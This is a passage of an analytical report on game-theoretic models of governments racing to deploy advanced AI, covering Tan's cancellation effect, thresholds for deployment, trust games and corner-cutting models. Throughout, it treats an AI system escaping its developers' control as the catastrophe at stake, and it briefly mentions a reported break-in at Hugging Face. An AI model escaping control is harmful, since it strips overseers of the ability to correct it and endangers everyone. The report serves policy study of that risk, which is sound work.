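A leader may also consider only the effects on their own country. Suppose deployment would bring 1 unit of benefit to that country and 1 unit to the rest of the world, while a catastrophe would cause 12 units of harm to the country and 300 to the whole world, including that country. At a one percent risk, the expected result is a gain of 0.87 units for the country (0.99 − 0.12) but a loss of 1.02 units for the whole world (1.98 − 3.00). A leader who counted only the country would accept any risk up to about 7.7 percent, while one who counted everybody would stop at about 0.7 percent.

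The gap arises because the deploying country receives half the benefit but suffers only a twenty-fifth of the loss. Bostrom mentions that the citizens of a leading country might gain more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might win exceptional profit and glory. If benefits and losses fell on everyone in the same proportions, the two leaders would accept the same risk. Jones's model assumes that they do, and population size cancels out of his equations.

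## How can a rival make the size of the catastrophe irrelevant to the choice?

A government with no rival can choose between deploying advanced AI and leaving things as they are. If a rival is about to deploy, things will change anyway, so the government has to compare its own deployment with its rival's. If the risk of catastrophe is the same either way, it gives the government no reason to prefer one to the other, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan published a formal model of this argument in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

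### The leader's payoff and the follower's

In the model, two governments each have a system they could deploy, and the game ends as soon as one of them does. That government is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader pays an investment cost, I. If the system stays under control, the follower receives a share S of the prize V, and the leader keeps the rest. If the system escapes control, each government loses D. Their average payoffs are:

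Leader: (1 − p)(1 − S)V − pD − I

Follower: (1 − p)SV − pD

In Tan's model, p falls as the leader spends more time on safety research before deploying, quickly at first and then more slowly. The examples here start when p has reached one percent. The prize also grows over time, following the kind of random path that financial economists use to model share prices, but the results below depend only on its size at the time of the decision.

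Because the risk is shared, the term −pD appears in both payoffs. A government prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Subtracting one from the other removes the term:

Leader − Follower = (1 − p)(1 − 2S)V − I

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The size of the catastrophe, D, no longer affects the choice, though the risk p still matters slightly because a leader whose system escapes control doesn't get the prize.

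Suppose the prize is 5 and D is 1,000, both in units of the investment cost. The risk is one percent, and the loser gets no share of the prize. The leader's payoff is 4.95 − 10 − 1, or −6.05, and the follower's is −10, so leading is better by 3.95. If D were a million, the payoffs would be −9,996.05 and −10,000, and leading would still be better by 3.95. Both governments would get zero if neither deployed, but each deploys to avoid being the follower, which can happen only if the other deploys.

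### Three thresholds for deploying

Tan gives three thresholds for how large the prize must be before deployment makes sense. At the preemption threshold, leading becomes better than following. At the survival threshold, the leader expects to do better than if nobody deployed. At the social threshold, the two countries together expect a gain. This threshold includes D twice, once for each country.

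| Threshold | Formula if the loser gets no share | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | I / (1 − p) | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Survival | (I + pD) / (1 − p) | 2.02 | 11.1 |
| Social | (I + 2pD) / (1 − p) | 3.03 | 21.2 |

When the prize lies between the first two thresholds, each government would deploy at an expected loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". When D rises from 100 to 1,000, the region widens from about 1 unit to about 10, because the survival threshold rises while the preemption threshold doesn't change. A worse catastrophe therefore leaves governments just as willing to deploy, but widens the range of prizes for which they do so at an expected loss.

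This width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. Tan's paper subtracts them in the opposite order, which reverses the sign, but it correctly concludes that the width grows with D. The paper's condition for the region to exist also wrongly depends on the current value of the prize. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives a condition that doesn't depend on it, D > IS / ((1 − 2S)p). If the loser gets nothing, any risk of any loss creates the region. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize and the risk is one percent, D must be above 50.

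Because the prize grows, it reaches the lowest threshold first. If the prize doubled every year while the risk stayed at one percent and D at 1,000, a government would deploy about three and a half years before it could expect to gain from it. Judged by the social threshold, which still leaves out the losses of every other country, deployment would come almost four and a half years too early.

The preemption threshold may be lower than 1.01. In the model, only the leader pays the investment cost, but by the time two systems are ready, both governments may already have spent the money. The cost then cancels too, so any prize above zero is enough to justify preemption.

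In other models, competitors also race at an expected loss. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that AI companies do this once the market passes a critical size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, disregard for the danger to others, and the contest for the prize. In Tan's model, disregard for the other country's loss explains the gap between the survival and social thresholds. The gap between the preemption and survival thresholds comes from the contest, and would remain even if each government fully counted its own possible ruin.

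Tan's result doesn't require leaders to see certain defeat as worse than a high chance of catastrophe. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, presents the suicide region as a place where states race for that reason, and some leaders may think that way. But in the example above, defeat is worth zero and ruin is worth minus 1,000, and the government still deploys because holding back would not make ruin any less likely. Learning how bad a catastrophe would be might change the mind of a leader who underrates it, but a leader caught by the cancellation effect could already know this and still deploy.

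The article also calls the risk of extinction a "cost of doing business" and contrasts the race with an ordinary market, where nobody would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding. The formulas give a similar result. At a 50 percent risk, with D at 1,000, the preemption threshold is just 2, although a deployer could expect a gain only if the prize were above 1,002.

### The premium for being the safer party

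So far the two systems have been equally dangerous. Suppose instead that Government A puts the risk from its own system at 1 percent and the risk from B's at 5 percent. With D at 1,000, A expects to lose 10 from ruin if it leads and 50 if B leads. Going first is therefore worth an extra 40 to A, on top of any prize. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and its general formula is:

D × (rival's risk − own risk)

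A would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Leading would give it −11, which is the expected loss from ruin plus the investment cost, while following would give it −50.

D affects the choice again, but a larger D now favours haste. The premium rises from 4 when D is 100 to 40 when D is 1,000, so the government that most fears a catastrophe has the strongest reason to hurry, as long as it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's.

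This reasoning is sound if its premises are true. If B is certain to deploy a system with a 5 percent risk, and A can prevent that by deploying one with a 1 percent risk, then A's deployment lowers the risk to both countries by four percentage points. Some developers may be careless. Rendall and colleagues mention a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

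But B can believe the same thing about A. At least one of them must then be wrong, yet both have a reason to deploy first. If each system actually carried a 5 percent risk, these beliefs would speed up deployment without making it safer. A government knows its own precautions in detail and may know little about its rival's, so it could easily overrate the difference.

Tan sees this kind of thinking in the leaders of AI companies. He cites Dario Amodei's case for keeping Anthropic among the leading developers so it can influence safety standards, and Elon Musk's presentation of xAI as a corrective to its competitors. He also includes Sam Altman's argument that US-led AI is the only protection against authoritarian alternatives. Altman's argument fits less well because it is about who controls a working system, not whose system is more likely to escape control.

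The formula can also favor waiting. If A thought B's system carried only a 0.5 percent risk, the premium would be −5, and A should let B go first unless the prize were worth more than about 6. A government that trusted its rival's engineers more than its own would have a selfish reason to hold back, though such governments may be rare.

### How certain must the rival's deployment be?

The cancellation rests on the assumption that if one government doesn't deploy, the other will. To see how much depends on this, let q be the chance that B deploys if A waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody does. With no share for the loser, waiting now costs A an average of q × pD instead of the full pD. The smallest prize for which A should deploy becomes:

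(I + (1 − q)pD) / (1 − p)

This is Tan's preemption threshold when q is 1 and his survival threshold when q is 0. The table shows some values in between, with the risk at one percent and the investment cost at 1.

| Chance that B deploys if A waits | D = 100 | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 2.02 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 6.06 | 51.5 |
| 0% | 2.02 | 11.1 | 102 |

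The top row, where A is certain that B will deploy, is the only one in which D has no effect. If A has even a 10 percent doubt, the threshold doubles when D is 1,000 and rises elevenfold when D is 10,000, so a large enough D makes a small doubt important. For a prize of 5 and a D of 1,000, A should wait if it puts the chance that B will deploy below about 60 percent.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the harm from a catastrophe also drops out of a country's choice if its rival accelerates development, because both countries then bear that harm whatever that country does. If the rival develops AGI carefully, the harm still affects the choice and can outweigh the advantage of coming first. Tan similarly expects a government to return to the survival threshold if it can confirm through monitoring that its rival will not be able to deploy for a long time.

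The chance that B deploys may also depend on what A does. Tan's game ends at the first deployment, so neither side can stop and see whether the other follows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A company that pauses can benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster, and when the danger is high enough, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium. The companies would lose only their profits in a catastrophe, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

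### Other assumptions behind the cancellation

Tan compares leading and following at a single moment, when safety research is equally advanced in both cases. This ignores the possibility that A's restraint would give B time to make its system safer. If B felt less pressed and used the time to cut its risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, A's threshold would rise to about 6, the same as if B had been safer from the start. Tan leaves the best time to deploy and the value of being able to wait for later research.

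A government that slows down might also still win. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country with a large enough lead can pause to make its system as safe as possible and still come first. Pausing then lowers the total chance of catastrophe even if the rival races. Each country has a threshold for how bad a catastrophe would be, above which it should pause whatever its rival does. The size of the loss matters here because the country's choice affects how likely the loss is, whereas Tan's follower can do nothing about the risk.

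Tan also treats the two governments' risks as a single event. Only the first deployment can cause ruin, which makes sense if a safe winner would stop the loser from deploying later. If the loser deployed anyway, and its system could fail for unrelated reasons, the combined risk would be 1.99 percent. If B was going to deploy in any case, A would then add almost a full percentage point of risk by deploying too. With D at 1,000, A would need a prize of about 11 to justify that, even if going first guaranteed it the prize. If the same hidden flaw would ruin both systems or neither, the second deployment would add no risk and the cancellation would hold.

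*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could cause a catastrophe in several independent ways, including the misuse of a system that its owners fully control, and that some of these could occur at many stages of development. If all these dangers are present whoever leads, the size of the catastrophe still cancels out of the choice. It affects the choice only to the extent that a second system adds dangers that the first did not bring.

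The assumption that the loser gets nothing could be wrong in either direction. If the loser received a quarter share, the preemption threshold would double to 2.02, still far below the 14.8 at which the deployer would expect to gain if D is 1,000. The reason to go first disappears only when the shares are equal, and Tan proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. Abraham and colleagues note that the second country might do better than the first by learning from its work. But defeat could also leave a country worse off than it is now. If a rival's safe victory left A worse off by twice the investment cost, perhaps through a loss of sovereignty, A would deploy even if the prize were worthless and it thought the two systems equally safe.

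Tan's governments are risk-neutral, meaning that they judge a gamble only by its average result. Ruin would still cancel out of the decision for a more cautious government if it were certain that its rival would deploy at the same risk, because caution would add the same weight to ruin whether the government deployed or not. The cautious government would need a larger prize to deploy without a rival, so competition would move it even further from the choice it would have made alone.

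A leader who thought it worse to cause a catastrophe than to suffer one would behave differently. If the leader considered a catastrophe caused by their own system 10 percent worse than one caused by the rival's, the preemption threshold would double to about 2 when D is 1,000. Tan's payoffs don't include this sense of responsibility, but his proposal to make the deployer post a large sum as security would have a similar effect.

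### Would a limited disaster stop the race?

Tan predicts that a serious but survivable AI accident, known as a warning shot, would not be enough to stop the race, although some researchers expect one to persuade governments to cooperate before something worse happens. He gives three examples: a trading system told to maximise returns sets off a financial crash, a program that balances an electricity grid cuts power to hospitals, or people use freely available models to create a new pathogen.

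His reason is the cancellation effect. Suppose an accident convinced both governments that D was 1,000 instead of 100. The survival threshold would rise from 2.02 to 11.1, but the preemption threshold would stay at 1.01, and both would deploy as before. If each also believed its own system carried a 1 percent risk and its rival's 5 percent, the premium for going first would rise from 4 to 40, and the accident would speed up the race. Tan adds that people who expect doom may value the future less, since they might not see it, and so do less to prevent catastrophe. He makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to lead to penalties for unsafe deployment or sharing of the gains, since these would change the payoffs.

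An accident could also make governments think catastrophe was more likely, but on Tan's assumptions this would barely help. If their estimate rose from 1 to 10 percent, the preemption threshold would rise only from 1.01 to 1.11.

An accident's effect on each government's beliefs about the other could matter much more. Suppose A had been certain that B would deploy, but now thinks there is only a 50 percent chance because B's leaders look as frightened as its own. If A also raises its estimate of D from 100 to 1,000, its threshold rises from 1.01 to 6.06. If A had kept the lower estimate, the threshold would have risen to only 1.52. Greater fear of catastrophe restrains A once it has some doubt that B will deploy. A disaster that both governments can see might produce both the fear and the doubt, but it might not if, for example, B blamed the accident on A's carelessness and carried on.

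Public opinion might also matter. Abraham and colleagues suggest that hurried development might cause minor accidents, and that a public backlash could then stall progress and shrink the advantage of coming first. In Tan's terms, V would fall. The backlash would need to reach both countries, because stalling only one might make the other more confident of winning.

Roussel and colleagues believe that opinion has already begun to shift, partly because of a growing number of incidents of unpredictable AI behaviour. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a later statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. In a 2023 poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This evidence shows that many people take the danger seriously, but not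 that accidents made them do so or that any government changed its plans. It is also consistent with Tan's view, because he accepts that estimates of D may rise. He disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about whether a higher estimate changes what a government should do.

In September 2026, a month after METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face, Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed for a slowdown. The timing doesn't prove that the break-in caused these appeals. The appeals are evidence against the assumption that every competitor will press on whatever the others do, but only weak evidence, since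 a company gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by slowing down.

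## Is this a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

A government that is unsure whether its rival will deploy must again consider how bad the catastrophe would be. Whether it should wait depends on how much it would gain by deploying alone and how likely it thinks its rival is to wait. If it would prefer to deploy even when sure that its rival will wait, the two governments may be in a prisoner's dilemma. If it would prefer to wait in that case, they have a problem of trust.

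### A game with a one-percent risk

The game below is an illustration and does not come from a published study. Two governments simultaneously choose whether to wait or deploy. The first system deployed has a one percent chance of escaping control, in which case each government loses D. Otherwise, the government that deployed it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both deploy, each is equally likely to be first, so the average payoff from the contest is zero and only the risk of catastrophe remains. The table shows Government A's payoff.

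| Choices | Formula | D = 50 | D = 200 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A deploys alone | 0.99 − 0.01D | 0.49 | −1.01 | −9.01 |
| Both deploy | −0.01D | −0.50 | −2.00 | −10.00 |
| A waits alone | −0.99 − 0.01D | −1.49 | −2.99 | −10.99 |

When D is 50, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by deploying whether B waits (0.49 against 0) or deploys (−0.50 against −1.49), and the same is true for B. Yet both would be better off if both waited than if both deployed. When D is 200, it is a trust game, because A still does better by deploying if B deploys but does better by waiting if B waits. The game changes at D = 99, which is also the break-even point for a government with no rival, because a government whose rival is certain to wait faces the same choice as one with no rival.

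*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a game with the same structure to answer Hunter Ash, who claimed that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". The essay shows that this is true only if ruin is no worse than winning is good. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust game at a 10 percent risk, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 percent. Strictly speaking, an agreement to wait needs no enforcement in a trust game, because neither side gains by breaking it alone.

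A ratio of 99 or more is plausible, according to the essay, because ruin would end human control of the future and probably kill everyone. Two of the more cautious planners in Charles Jones's growth model had lower ratios, of 19 and 52. Two governments with ratios that low would be in a prisoner's dilemma at a one percent risk, so the essay's title is too strong for this case, though its footnotes allow for the exception.

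Whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game depends as much on the estimate of the risk as on the value of D. Two governments that put D at 50 would be in a prisoner's dilemma at a one percent risk but in a trust game at 2.9 percent.

In another case, neither government wants even mutual restraint. For example, when winning is worth 2, losing is worth −1 and D is 20, each government expects to gain about 0.3 if both deploy and nothing if both wait. The essay calls this "Deadlock" and notes that it arises only when the risk is low and the gain from winning is larger than the harm from losing.

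### How much trust is enough?

In the illustration, deploying improves A's average result from the contest by 0.99 whatever B does. If B waits, A gets the prize instead of nothing. If B deploys, A gets an even chance instead of near-certain defeat. But deploying adds to the risk of ruin only if B would have waited. If r is the chance that B waits, A should wait when the added risk costs at least as much as the contest is worth:

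r × 0.01D ≥ 0.99, or r ≥ 99/D

When D is 200, A should wait if it believes there is at least a 49.5 percent chance that B will wait too. When D is 1,000, a 9.9 percent chance is enough. The worse the catastrophe would be, the less the governments need to trust each other in order to wait. If D is below 99, A should deploy even if it is certain that B will wait.

These figures assume that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a trust game never becomes a prisoner's dilemma, however bad losing is, because A can't lose to a rival that is certain to wait. But the severity of a loss greatly affects how much trust A needs.

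| Cost of a rival's safe win | Trust needed if D = 200 | Trust needed if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 84% | 38% |
| As bad as ruin | 99% | 98% |

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers the kind of state described in the bottom row. It adopts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Such a state considers being at a rival's mercy as bad as going extinct. In one example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It decides to build one because 10 percent is the smaller risk.

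Katzke and Futerman nevertheless call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, because each state would hold back if it expected the other to. They think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, and their sample payoffs fit that view. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 2 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone (the printed table appears to swap the last two). A state with those payoffs should cooperate if it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance that the other will.

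The American example requires much more confidence in the other side. If its own system carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 90 percent sure that China will. If the risk is 1 percent, it would have to be 99 percent sure. A safer system therefore makes restraint harder to justify for a state that fears defeat as much as catastrophe.

Their case for imperfect inspections therefore depends on racing being very dangerous. They argue that a project that promised to give one state dominance could provoke rivals to attack it, and that a superintelligent system that remained under control would give the few people who ran it enough power to end American democracy. If these dangers raised the total risk to 50 percent, the United States would need to be only 50 percent sure that China would comply. If the total risk were one percent, their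 argument would give much less reason for optimism about imperfect inspections.

The two governments may also disagree about D. Suppose A puts it at 1,000 and B at 50. A would wait if it saw a 10 percent chance that B would wait too, but B prefers to deploy whatever A does. If A knows this, it deploys as well. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both assume that the two countries view the costs the same way.

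### If the second system adds its own risk

If each system carried its own independent one percent risk, the total risk would be 1.99 percent when both governments deployed, and each would expect to lose 0.0199D. When D is 200, that is a loss of 3.98, while a government that waits as the other deploys expects to lose only 2.99. A should then wait even if it is sure that B will deploy, because accepting defeat is better than adding its own system's risk to B's.

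If D is below 99, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. If D is above 100, each should wait whatever the other does. The trust game almost disappears, because it remains only between 99 and 100, where each government does best to wait if its rival waits and to deploy if its rival deploys. In the discussion below *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author calls the case above 100 a "Harmony" game and accepts that it could matter if a loser's AI could still cause ruin. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) similarly doubts that AI is clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly".

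Most of the formal models exclude this possibility. The essay assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one, and Roussel and colleagues end their race when one state succeeds. The second system could also add less risk than the first. If it added only a quarter of a percentage point, perhaps because the two shared most of their flaws, D would have to be above 396 before A should wait when its rival deploys.

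### When waiting costs only part of the chance to win

A government in the illustration gives up all chance of winning if it waits while its rival deploys. Abraham and colleagues assume that it gives up only some of that chance. Both countries in their model keep developing AGI, at a careful or a faster pace, and exactly one of them will reach it first. If only one of them hurries, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either hurries, both bear a cost c, which includes the danger of losing control. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if:

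(0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second) > c

The left side is what a country gains by hurrying while its rival is careful, before counting the added risk. If c is larger than this gain, the countries are in a trust game instead, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

In the illustration, coming first is worth 2 more than coming second, and a one percent risk makes c equal to 0.01D. If the careful country has no chance of coming first, the formula gives a trust game when D is above 100, nearly the same as before. If the careful country has a 20 percent chance, D only has to be above 60, and with a 40 percent chance, above 20. Care is easier to sustain when it reduces a country's chance of coming first by less.

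Roussel and colleagues also let one state start with a lead. A state that pauses runs no risk from its own system and can still win, while one that races is faster but runs their assumed 15 percent risk. They sort the outcomes into four "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than ruin.
- **Trust:** both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.
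- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses, but the one behind races to overtake it.

Their formulas give how bad ruin must be before a state should pause. The table applies them to two evenly matched states. It shows how much worse ruin is than total defeat, as a multiple of the difference between total defeat and a safe win.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
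|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but twice the uncertainty about building superintelligence | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first row, but the loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1% risk, otherwise as in the first row | 3.8 | 4.2 |

In the first row, the states race if the loss from ruin is below 1.6. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a problem of trust, and above 8.9 they both pause. Uncertainty favours pausing because it makes a burst of speed less likely to decide the race. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited now but growing.

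When one state has a lead, the two states can have different thresholds for pausing. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and the risk of ruin is 15 percent. The leader should pause even against a racing rival once the loss from ruin exceeds 1.4. The rival has less to lose and keeps racing until that loss exceeds 3.6. Between those values, the leader usually wins safely by pausing, but its example can't persuade the rival to stop.

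In this model, a state gains speed only by giving up safety, so accepting a one percent risk adds very little speed and raises its chance of beating a pausing rival from 50 percent to only 52.5 percent. In the units of the illustration, D, the harm from ruin, would have to be only about 9 for a pause to make sense, compared with 99. The last row of the table therefore doesn't show that ruin must be far worse to justify a pause at a one percent risk than at a 15 percent risk.

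The figures of 9 and 99 differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much a government loses by waiting. Roussel and colleagues assume that a government still developing its system might lose only a few percentage points by being careful. The figure of 99 better suits the stylised case, where the rival already has a system ready to use and a government that waits could lose the whole contest.

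### Repeated choices

Governments make this choice more than once, so Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI. If both countries knew which round would be the last, each would hurry in that round. Neither would then have a reason to be careful in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. Because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the threat of future punishment can keep both countries careful.

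In the first version, each country picks a pace and keeps to it. Suppose the benefit of hurrying against a careful rival exceeds the harm from the added risk by 1 unit. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development must be worth at least 0.11 units more per round than hurrying to keep both countries careful. If the chance is 50 percent, it must be worth at least 1 unit more. Restraint is therefore hardest when both sides think AGI is close.

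The second version lets countries react. Both develop carefully until one hurries, and after that both hurry for good, a strategy known as a grim trigger. If the ordinary returns are the same at either pace, the condition for restraint becomes simple:

c > chance that AGI arrives in a round × gain from hurrying

A country that breaks the arrangement has a head start only until its rival responds, but both then face the higher risk whenever AGI arrives. With the illustration's figures, if a careful country has no chance against a hurrying one, the gain is 1 and c is 0.01D. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in a round, D only has to be above 10 for restraint to hold, rather than above 100. Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma with D at 50 could therefore both remain careful. Abraham and colleagues stress that this works only if each country can detect when the other hurries. A round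 is effectively the time detection takes, so slow detection makes cheating more attractive.

Repeated play doesn't always help rivals cooperate. It lets them punish each other, which can sustain restraint but can also prolong a conflict. Root (2026) models the United States and China in another study for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his single-round game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. He then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough in AGI, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes the accumulated risk of existential and systemic harm. As in the illustration, a large enough shared danger gives the rivals a reason to cooperate.

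### What the rival would do if one waited

Tan and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* draw opposite conclusions from comparing AI with nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, Tan argues, waiting preserves the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike is. Waiting in his race to AGI prevents nothing. The essay argues that AI does have the same structure as a nuclear standoff when the danger is large enough. In its nuclear example, each side gets 0 if neither strikes and −2 if it strikes first and suffers retaliation, so it refrains as long as the other does. If the other is going to strike, it prefers to strike too, because it would get −4 instead of the −5 it would get by doing nothing.

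The two views are mathematically compatible. In the illustration, the cancellation effect means that if B deploys, A does 0.99 better by deploying than by waiting, whatever the value of D. D affects A's choice only if B might wait, and Tan assumes that B won't. This assumption makes r zero in the formula for trust, so no value of D is large enough to make A wait.

Mutual deployment is also an equilibrium of the trust game. If each government assumed, as Tan does, that the other would deploy, both would deploy and both would be right. His result therefore describes one of the two ways a trust game can end. It can't show that the governments would fail to reach the other outcome, mutual restraint, because it starts by assuming that each expects the other to deploy.

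So far, r has been the chance that B waits whatever A does. B's choice might instead depend on A's. Suppose B always deploys if A does, but waits with probability r if A waits. Deploying then gives A −0.01D for certain, because B always follows. Waiting gives A zero if B also waits, and −0.99 − 0.01D if B doesn't. Waiting is at least as good when:

r ≥ 99 / (99 + D)

When D is 200, the trust A needs falls from 49.5 to 33 percent. The change is greatest when D is 50. No amount of trust was enough before, but now A should wait if it thinks there is at least a 66 percent chance that B will wait too if A does. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because A can no longer hope to deploy alone.

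B can respond in this way only if it notices A's deployment before the contest is over. Hunter Ash's main objection to the nuclear analogy is that if one side built a superintelligent system in secret and kept control of it, the other could not build its own in reply. Tan assumes something similar when he ends his game at the first deployment. If they are right, a government deciding whether to wait can rely only on what it already believes about its rival. But if a new system took months to become decisive and the rival could see this happening, the rival would have time to respond, and the prospect of that response would give both governments a reason to wait.

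## Does the risk stay at one percent once there is a race?

A race can raise the risk itself, as well as affect whether and when a government accepts it. This report has so far mostly treated the one percent as fixed, but competitors may drop precautions to save time, and the first government to deploy may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Even a risk that stays small adds up if governments take it repeatedly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave competition among developers and states a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, although their definition of catastrophe included disasters much milder than ruin.

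### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A one percent risk corresponds to a safety level of 0.99.

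A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus the enmity between them, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

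Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. The team behind considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it drops all its precautions. The leader must then lower its own safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. To keep the risk at one percent, it would need a lead of 0.99.

The average risk depends on how many teams there are, how hostile they are and what they know. The table uses the paper's formulas with µ = 2.

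| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race can be more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If every team knows every capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close, even if both are very capable. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception: when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everybody's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

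Competition rarely leaves the risk as low as one percent in this model. For the risk to be that low with two teams and an enmity of 1, µ would have to be about 12 if each team knew only its own capability, and about 100 if each knew both teams' capabilities. But a disaster in the model is never worse than total defeat, so hostile teams have little reason to be careful. Governments that thought ruin far worse than defeat would keep more of their precautions, and Roussel and colleagues found that a pause became possible once they allowed for this.

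In this model, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that a state with a lower score sometimes wins. They find that knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. In one of their examples, the threshold is the point where a lead of 0.5 in score gives about a 95 percent chance of winning. If luck matters more than that, this knowledge makes the race safer on average, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. They also find that the danger grows when the loser's own tests can cause a disaster, since each state's safety then depends partly on the other's care.

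Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Openness had a similar effect when the gap was small. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the United States rushed to launch its own and succeeded within four months. The paper gives one case for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, which shows that these reactions can happen but not how often they do. A faster missile programme also doesn't prove that anyone neglected safety.

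The country that is behind may take more risks than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each choose between using a risky technology at once and waiting until they understand it better. A state that is far behind waits because it would probably lose anyway, while one that has caught up can hope to win without taking the risk. The danger is greatest when a hostile state is somewhat behind but still has a chance of winning, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a closer race is always more dangerous when capabilities are public. A government therefore can't tell from theory alone whether holding back a rival's technology would make a catastrophe less likely.

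Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety research can increase the risk a state takes. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a system with a 1 percent risk or a more powerful version with a 5 percent risk, and it chooses the cautious one because 5 percent is too much. Research then halves both risks. If the state now accepts the powerful version at 2.5 percent, the risk it takes has risen from 1 to 2.5 percent. Further improvements would eventually bring even the powerful version's risk below 1 percent.

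Governments are more tempted to deploy when they have more to lose by waiting. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that even wars between smaller powers could lead states to accept weaker safeguards, though it acknowledges that states might become more cautious instead.

In one model, cutting corners seems advisable when the risk is small. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that have earned others the most. Some players are always careful, some never are, and others are careful until a rival is not. Careless players move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings.

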